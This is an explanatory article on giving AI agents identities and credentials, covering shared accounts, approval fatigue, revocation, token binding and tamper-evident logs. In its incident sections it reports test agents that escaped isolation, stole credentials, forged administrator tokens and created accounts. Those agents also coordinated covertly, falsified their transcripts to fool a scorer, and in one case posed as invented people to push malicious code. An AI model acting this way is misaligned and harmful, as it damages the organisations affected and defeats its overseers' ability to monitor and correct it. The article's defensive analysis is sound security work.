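With its own account, "table-cleaner" could use up only its own allowance. But the company would still have to decide how to apply the limit to the agent's forty copies. If each copy may spend $100, together they can spend $4,000. If they share a single limit of $100, one faulty copy can use up the money the others need. The company could instead count spending by session, even on a shared account, provided that a program outside the agent assigns the session numbers.

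Alarms for unusual behaviour also depend on how the company groups requests. If "table-cleaner" has its own account and has only ever deleted temporary tables, an attempt to delete "orders" stands out. On "data-tools", where engineers also delete ordinary tables, the same command might look normal.

A separate account gives the alarm a cleaner record of the agent's past behavior but doesn't make the agent predictable. An agent that receives a new kind of task may behave unusually for a good reason. False alarms matter more if the system acts on them automatically. Microsoft lets companies block agents that its software flags as risky, and blocking is the only response available for an agent using its own identity. A false alarm could therefore stop a useful job.

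### Separate authors and approvers

Companies often require someone other than the author to approve a change to important software. A review system can enforce this by comparing account names. If two agents share the account "data-tools", the system can't distinguish one agent reviewing the other's work from an agent approving its own, so it has to allow both or forbid both.

When a change must be approved by someone other than its author, a borrowed account can work better than a separate one. Suppose Alice asks a coding agent to change the backup script. If the agent submits the change as Alice, she can't approve it, so a colleague has to review it. If the agent submits it under its own account, Alice can approve it, and the change goes through with only one person involved. To prevent this, the system has to record who gave the agent the task and treat that person as an author too. A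 credential that names both the agent and the user could provide that record.

Neither arrangement helps if the agent can also use a second engineer's account, because it could write the change under one name and approve it under the other.

Two agents that run on the same model may overlook the same mistake, so separate accounts don't guarantee independent opinions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend approval by several agents when the stakes are moderate, and by a person as well when they are high.

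### Human approval and the habit of clicking "allow"

An agent's program can ask Alice to approve a delete command before sending it, even if the agent uses her account. This safeguard depends more on identifying the approver than on identifying the agent. If Alice approves requests on a website where her agent can log in as her, the agent can approve its own requests. The company could give the agent an account that can't approve anything, but it would also have to keep the agent from using Alice's.

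The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want the system's designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions need approval. Their examples include resetting systems and deleting critical records. They also want a person to review any request to delete logs before it is carried out.

NIST warns that when agents ask for approval too often, users learn to click "allow" by reflex to keep the work moving. It compares this with an attack in which criminals send login requests to someone's phone until the person accepts one. Reflexive approval also undermines accountability, because the user is recorded as approving an action they may not have read about.

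*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Reviewing the code doesn't make up for this, because a command that deletes data or reads a secret may leave no trace in the code.

Developers who knew of security or privacy problems approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. Warnings alone may therefore do little. Heavy use of agents might also explain the difference, if it makes people more likely both to hear about problems and to stop reading prompts. The sample wasn't representative of developers in general, and the answers relied on people's memories of what they did.

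*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt hadn't made the command's effects clear, so some cases must involve both problems. A prompt to run "python3 setup.py", for instance, looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do. These figures can't show how often automatic approval leads to damage, because they leave out sessions in which nothing went wrong.

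*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on interviews and a survey, suggests that people who approve everything may be tired or trying to meet a deadline, so a company shouldn't assume that they trust the agent. It also points out that agents look for another way after a refusal. Someone who refuses one delete command may soon have to judge a different command with the same effect.

The OpenID Foundation group recommends that people set rules in advance and approve individual actions only in specified circumstances. This reduces prompts, but *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites earlier research showing that a permission set in advance may not suit a later situation.

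Such rules can also make a separate identity necessary again. Suppose the company wants the database to require approval whenever "table-cleaner" deletes a table that isn't temporary. If the agent uses Alice's account and nothing else distinguishes its requests, the database also has to require approval when Alice deletes such a table herself.

### Stopping one agent

At 03:13 on Saturday, the engineer on duty notices that "table-cleaner" is deleting tables it shouldn't. How easily the engineer can cut off its access depends on the account it uses:

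| How "table-cleaner" logs in | What the engineer has to cancel | Who else loses access |
|---|---|---|
| Its own account | That account | Nobody, but all forty copies of the agent lose access |
| "data-tools" | The shared key | Eleven other agents and three engineers |
| Alice's account | Her password, and any keys, tokens and open sessions the agent can use | Alice, and any other agent that uses her account |

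The first case takes the least work. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* describes how an administrator selects the agent from a list and chooses "Disable". An administrator can also disable a blueprint, a template for creating agent identities. Stopping only one of the forty copies requires a separate credential for each session, or some way to shut down that copy on its server.

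If the agent uses "data-tools", someone has to create a new key and give it to eleven agents and three engineers while keeping it from "table-cleaner". This is difficult if several agents read their keys from the same file. If nobody knows which of the twelve agents is at fault, all of them have to stay disconnected until someone finds out. The engineer may hesitate to interrupt so much other work, and the faulty agent can keep deleting tables in the meantime.

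If the agent uses Alice's account, the engineer who disables that account may lock out the person who best understands the agent and could help restore the data. Changing Alice's password may not cancel her existing keys and tokens, so the engineer must find those too. Once Alice logs in again on the same laptop, the agent may regain access unless someone has stopped it.

If the agent has been using its own token in Alice's name, the engineer can simply cancel that token and leave the rest of Alice's access alone. A separate credential is enough in this case, even without a separate account.

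The company can also stop an agent by shutting down its program, whichever account it uses. But this doesn't stop copies running elsewhere or a thief who has the agent's key.

### How token lifetime limits the damage

Cancelling an account may not end access immediately. If a service checks only a token's signature and expiry time, it will keep accepting the token after the company cancels it. The OpenID Foundation group therefore recommends that services check whether a token is still valid, using either a list of cancelled tokens or the server that issued it.

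A short token lifetime limits the damage if a service does neither. Suppose the engineer stops the authorization server from issuing new tokens to "table-cleaner", which already has one that lasts five minutes. At one request a second, the agent can make at most 300 more requests. With one of the four-month tokens that the OpenID group's members found in use, it could make about ten million. The group considers such a token a permanent key in practice. A company that relies on these tokens has to know that they exist and needs a reliable way to cancel them.

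Even five minutes is too long for an administrator to wait for a credential to expire when a single command can delete a table. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* therefore has the enforcement point check an off switch on every request. The check has to be fast because it delays every action.

Short-lived tokens also achieve little if the agent keeps a refresh token and can use it to get a new access token every five minutes. The OpenID group warns that an agent may still have a working refresh token after it finishes its task.

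If the agent's short-lived tokens are in Alice's name, the authorization server can cut off the agent without cutting off Alice only if it can distinguish the agent's requests for new tokens from hers.

### A register of agents and their owners

When an alarm names "table-cleaner", the engineer on duty needs to find out what the agent is for and whom to call. Rules and revocation also depend on knowing which agents exist and which credentials they use. A company therefore needs a register. The entry for "table-cleaner" might contain:

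- **Owner:** Alice, and a colleague who can act when she is away
- **Purpose:** deleting temporary tables that are more than a week old
- **Access:** its account, its keys and the rules that apply to it
- **Location:** the servers where it runs
- **Next review:** the date by which Alice must confirm that the company still needs it

The owner can say whether the agent was supposed to delete "orders" and can decide whether it should run again. If Alice leaves, someone else has to take over the agent or shut it down. Closing her account won't automatically shut down "table-cleaner" if the agent has a separate one.

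Refusing access to anything outside the register, as the six cyber agencies advise, can keep out an unknown agent that presents its own key. But if an unregistered agent logs in to a database as Alice, its login looks like that of an employee with permission to be there. The register works only if the company also keeps agents from using people's accounts, or has another way to recognise agents that do.

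A register can also be incomplete because nobody told its administrators about an agent. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* recommends comparing several sources, such as the company's code, its running programs and the credentials it has issued. An agent that exists in the code but never runs is a minor discrepancy, but a running program that holds a credential and doesn't appear in any code is much more worrying. The paper's tool for finding agents in code isn't yet part of its running system.

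### Safeguards that work under any account

A sandbox restricts an agent based on where the agent runs, so it works whichever account the agent uses. But if the container running "table-cleaner" can reach the database, and the agent has a key that allows deletion, the agent can still delete the "orders" table.

Blocking the container's connection to the production database would protect the database, even from an agent with Alice's password, unless the agent had another route. The company needs to know which container to block, but not which account the agent will use. This is harder on Alice's laptop, because blocking the whole machine would stop her as well.

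These restrictions apply to everything in the container. If "table-cleaner" and "backup-checker" share a container, the company can't use a simple network block to stop only one of them from reaching the database. It can put them in separate containers, which distinguishes them by location without giving them separate accounts.

Reviewing agents' transcripts doesn't require separate accounts either. A person or a monitoring program can look for a request to delete "orders", and the transcript identifies the session even if twelve agents share a key. To prevent the deletion, the review must happen before the agent's program sends the command. A later review can only help the company limit the damage, and either kind can miss a delete command hidden in a script.

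A recent backup would let the company restore the table without first finding out who deleted it. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more autonomy, more than half of the answers called for agents with clear limits, visible actions or reversible effects. A backup makes a deletion reversible whichever account the agent used, as long as the agent can't delete the backup too.

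## Does a separate identity help when an agent takes other credentials?

Suppose "backup-checker" has its own account, which can only read the backup logs, and it finds a key that Alice left in a configuration file. If the agent uses that key, it can do whatever the key allows, and the storage service records those actions under Alice's name. The agent is then using a borrowed credential even though Alice's company gave it a separate identity, and this time Alice hasn't agreed to it.

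An agent with enough access can also create a new account, and its actions then appear under a name that no administrator chose. Agents did both in 2026, during tests of AI models' hacking skills in which the testers had switched off some of the usual safeguards.

### Two investigations of one intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent has to attack a target program. OpenAI intended to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents got around both restrictions and looked on Hugging Face for material about the test.

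The agents found working credentials that Hugging Face's users had exposed on the internet. On 10 July, one agent found 14 of them in a public dataset and shared them with the others. Over the next three days, the agents broke into Hugging Face's own systems and took more credentials, including those for its cloud servers, private network, code repositories and internal chat. They also used exposed credentials to get into four accounts at four other services, according to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*.

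A login with one of those exposed tokens identifies the Hugging Face user it belongs to. It doesn't identify OpenAI, whatever account the agent has there. The two companies therefore investigated separately at first:

| Date | What Hugging Face knew | What OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | It announced that an AI agent system had broken in, but didn't know whose. | It had not connected the intrusion with its tests. |
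| 17 July | No change | It contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19 July | No change | An alert about unusual identity-related calls led it to an ExploitGym test, but not to Hugging Face. |
| 20 July | It learned that the agents were probably OpenAI's. | It found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company again. |

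Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the intrusion was "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system" and that the company used its own AI to detect and analyse it. A later Hugging Face timeline, which skybrian quotes on a link-sharing page, covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face reconstructed them from logs the agent had left on a code sandbox, a rented space for running programs. The logs contained far more information about the attacker than the account names did.

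Recognising that an agent was involved didn't establish who was running it. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported on 20 July that an AI agent was behind the breach, but OpenAI didn't publicly identify itself until the next day.

The stolen credentials eventually connected the two investigations. When OpenAI told Hugging Face which credentials it had found, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in response to the intrusion into its own systems. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and an outside account that the agents had used for storage. A server name is a useful clue but not proof, since an attacker could have broken into OpenAI's server and worked from there.

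### Tracing messages to agents

Inside OpenAI, the account names were little help either. Many of the test programs had used the same credential for an internal service that supplies software packages. The agents had turned this service into a message board, where they posted under made-up names.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) nevertheless traced nearly all of a sample of messages to their authors. A small team from METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 agent transcripts and a copy of the main message board. The team estimates that roughly 1,200 agents used the board and 700 joined the attack.

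METR picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that posted each one. It found the exact action for 93 messages and the probable agent for six more, but could not identify who posted the remaining one.

This is good attribution for agents without separate accounts, but it required nearly complete transcripts. METR had earlier worked with a selection of about 285 transcripts. When OpenAI used that smaller set to trace around 300 messages about the attack, it could attribute only a quarter of them. Hugging Face had no access to OpenAI's transcripts, so it couldn't have used this method.

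METR could establish some details only roughly:

- **Timing:** The transcripts didn't give a time for each action, so METR estimated them. In its checks, the typical error was about 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours.
- **Missing activity:** Some transcripts ended early, and others lost part of their contents when the agent's container restarted.
- **Models:** About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR couldn't rule out that other models had played a small part.
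- **Analysis:** METR relied on AI agents to read most of the material, and they made mistakes that the team took some time to notice.

METR spent about $400,000 worth of computing credits on both tracing the agents and studying their reasoning and cooperation.

The agents had trouble identifying one another too. On 13 July, one of them posted that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted action. Some agents then began to sign their messages with private keys, and METR counted 429 signed messages from 19 keys. A signature could show that two messages came from the holder of the same key, but nobody had checked who held a key when it first appeared. At least one agent also seems to have trusted a signature without verifying it.

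### False identities in a UK government test

The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test in which agents that the institute had deliberately given internet access acted against real people and organisations. The institute's technical paper, quoted in a blog post by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), counts 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 attempts at two exercises between 25 and 28 July. Willison also notes that the attempts caused no known harm.

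The actions came from ten of the 122 runs, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* (2026). AISI tested seven models, but Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two.

In the Mythos 5 case, the agent researched an open-source project's maintainers, invented online identities and pressed one of them to approve malicious code. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that when someone challenged the agent, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under another name. The maintainer rejected the code.

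AISI could have given this agent a separate identity on its own systems, and the maintainer would still have seen only the invented people. Banning one of them might not have kept the agent out, since it could have invented another. The project was safer relying on code review, which works regardless of who submits the code.

AISI's security team discovered the problem on 28 July when it noticed unusual data leaving AISI's research systems. The team could connect that traffic to AISI's own test, but an outsider looking at the false accounts could not easily have connected them to the test.

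### Intrusions that two organisations missed

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. It found three incidents in which Claude had entered an organisation's live systems without permission. The incidents involved six runs, four of them against the same organisation, according to a passage of Anthropic's post that Willison quotes.

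The State of AI reports that the earliest intrusions dated from April and that two of the three organisations hadn't noticed them. Those two couldn't have asked whose agent was responsible, because they didn't know anyone had broken in.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the internet access to a mistake in the setup of an outside partner's test environment. Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet connection. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a later scan of 481 million transcripts found four models that had reached the open internet, all in tests built by the same partner. Anthropic says it notified everyone affected.

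| Who was affected | Could they tell that an agent was acting? | Could they tell whose it was? |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Yes, by 16 July | Only on 20 July, with OpenAI's help |
| The open-source project in AISI's test | Uncertain, because the agent posed as people | The false names didn't identify AISI |
| The three organisations in Anthropic's review | Two hadn't noticed an intrusion | Those two depended on Anthropic to tell them |

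### What separate accounts might have changed

Separate accounts would probably have been most useful inside OpenAI. If each agent had had its own credential, the package service's log could have shown which agents were writing to the message board, at least until they obtained other credentials. It might also have shown that hundreds of supposedly isolated agents were using the same few places. OpenAI says in early July the significance of the agents' communication wasn't apparent to the leaders of its incident response.

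But on 27 June, even without such a log, OpenAI's staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym test and to the message board. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. More precise names in the log wouldn't necessarily have changed that decision.

OpenAI removed the shared credential from new test programs on 5 and 6 July, before the attack on Hugging Face. Its report describes removing the credential, not replacing it with one for each agent, so the attack doesn't show that separate identities don't help. By 9 July, agents had obtained anonymous access tokens that lasted a year, which gave them no identity in place of the shared one.

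The models had also created 22 administrator accounts for themselves, which OpenAI's staff deleted on 20 July. Cancelling an agent's official account would not have affected these, so anyone trying to stop an agent has to look for accounts it has made as well as the one it was given.

The alert of 19 July is mild evidence for separate identities, though not specifically for giving them to agents. It concerned unusual calls associated with the package service's roles. A package service normally does much the same thing every day, so unusual behaviour under its identity stands out more than it would under an agent's.

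OpenAI's plan to prevent another incident focuses on isolating networks, confining agents, monitoring them and responding faster. It doesn't list a separate identity for each agent. OpenAI estimates that the system it now uses to monitor models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

Nobody has rerun any of these incidents with different accounts, so it isn't known whether separate identities would have prevented any step or saved investigators time. The figures also can't be used to estimate how often agents take credentials in ordinary work, because both AISI and Anthropic were testing agents on hacking. Ten of AISI's 122 runs is about one in 12, while six of Anthropic's 141,006 is about one in 23,500. AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, whereas Anthropic's count covers runs where access was merely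 possible.

The cases show that an agent can act under identities other than the one its operator chose. A company therefore needs to protect the credentials an agent might find, as well as those it gives the agent. If the company replaces the agent's key with a safer token but leaves Alice's old key in a shared folder, the agent can still use Alice's key.

### Tokens that work only with a private key

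The exposed Hugging Face tokens worked for agents that had merely found them. Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), which NIST recommends, is meant to prevent this. It became an IETF standard in 2023 and works roughly as follows:

1. The program creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key and can share the public one.
2. When it asks for a token, it sends the public key and uses the private key to sign the request. The authorization server puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token.
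3. For every later request, the program signs a small proof. This contains the address it is contacting, the type of request, the time, a number it hasn't used before and a fingerprint of the token.
4. The receiving service checks the signature, compares the key with the fingerprint in the token, and checks that the proof is recent and matches the request.

Suppose "backup-checker" finds Alice's token in an old log file. If the token is bound to a key that exists only on her laptop, the agent can't sign the required proof, so the storage service refuses the request. If the log also contains one of her proofs, the agent could try to reuse it for a short time, but only for the same type of request to the same address. The service can block this too by recording the unique number in each proof and rejecting repeats.

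This would protect against many of the leaks that come from pasting a token into a script or dataset, but not if someone pasted the private key along with the token. It would also make tokens less convenient, because people often paste them into scripts so that they will work anywhere. A company would have to apply the same protection to its employees' tokens and find another solution for older services that accept only passwords or fixed keys.

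### When the agent controls the machine

Key-bound tokens give much less protection if the agent has taken over Alice's laptop. If the private key is in an ordinary file, the agent can copy it along with the token and use both elsewhere. If the key is in a security chip that prevents export, the agent can't copy it but can still use the chip to sign requests. The storage service receives a valid token and a valid proof, so its log names Alice.

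The chip still makes the agent easier to stop. Once the company disconnects the laptop, the agent can no longer get new signatures. If it had copied the key, it could continue from another machine until the company cancelled the key or token.

A credential can also be tied to the runtime, the environment where a program runs. If a service checks that each request comes from the approved environment, a token copied to another machine won't work there. Some systems check the environment only when they issue the credential, as with workload identity tokens, so a copy may still work elsewhere until it expires.

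This check doesn't help much when the agent is already inside the approved environment. An agent that fully controls a server may be able to deceive the helper program that identifies the other programs there. It could then obtain credentials meant for any program registered to run on that server. Giving each agent its own server, or at least its own virtual machine, reduces the number of identities it could take.

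Short lifetimes are most useful against old credentials that someone forgot about. A five-minute token in a dataset from last month no longer works. But an agent that controls a server can use each new token the server gets, so the short lifetime limits the agent only after the company stops the renewals. Some of the credentials that OpenAI's agents took from Hugging Face's servers were temporary. The agents needed less than 13 hours to go from running commands on one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers.

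| Defence | Someone copies a token to another machine | The agent controls the machine that holds the key |
|---|---|---|
| Token bound to a private key | The service refuses it without the key. | The agent can sign requests. It can also copy the key unless hardware protects it. |
| Credential tied to the runtime | The service refuses it, if it checks the environment on every request. | The request comes from the approved environment, so the check passes. |
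| Short lifetime | The copy soon stops working. | The agent can renew the token until someone cuts off the machine. |
| Log that the agent can't edit | The log records what the token did, but under its owner's name. | Earlier entries survive, but the machine may supply false information for new ones. |

All the token defences also depend on keeping secret the key that the authorization server uses to sign tokens. OpenAI's agents obtained the package service's signing key on 13 July and made themselves an administrator token, which the service accepted. Six days later, agents running on a different model found material left over from the forgery and made another administrator token. Someone with a signing key can choose the name, permissions and expiry time in a token, so a log that takes the name from the token will record whatever name they chose. Cancelling the forged token isn't enough,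 so the company has to replace the signing key.

### Logs that the agent can't edit

ExploitGym's agents had a reason to falsify their records. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check their transcripts for cheating. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined, in which an agent had falsified the record of an action.

The cases METR found were small, obvious tests. It found no agent that had successfully rewritten earlier parts of its transcript, but it couldn't rule this out, and subtle changes would have been harder to detect. METR's copy of the message board was made on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to OpenAI's systems, so agents could have changed or deleted some messages before then.

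OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate records of the agents' actions affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. METR, however, found false results in the transcripts OpenAI gave it. Both could be true if the monitors use a record other than those transcripts, but the two reports came out on the same day and neither resolves the discrepancy.

An investigator can check a transcript against the receiving service's log, as long as the service keeps that log on a server the agent can't reach. But the log can't record what the agent did inside its container, so a company may also want a monitor running outside the container.

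An agent may still be able to change a log like the enforcement point's, in which each entry contains the previous entry's fingerprint. If it changes entry 400 of 1,000, the fingerprint in entry 401 no longer matches. But an agent that can edit the whole log could recalculate the remaining fingerprints so that everything matches again. If the company had saved the fingerprint of entry 1,000 somewhere else, the saved fingerprint would differ from the new one and reveal the change.

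The agent must not be able to reach the logging system's credentials either. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents read 956 secrets from a central store, including credentials for the company's own security monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't report that they used these to alter any logs, but a company that keeps such credentials in the same store as its other secrets is relying on the agent not to try to alter the logs.
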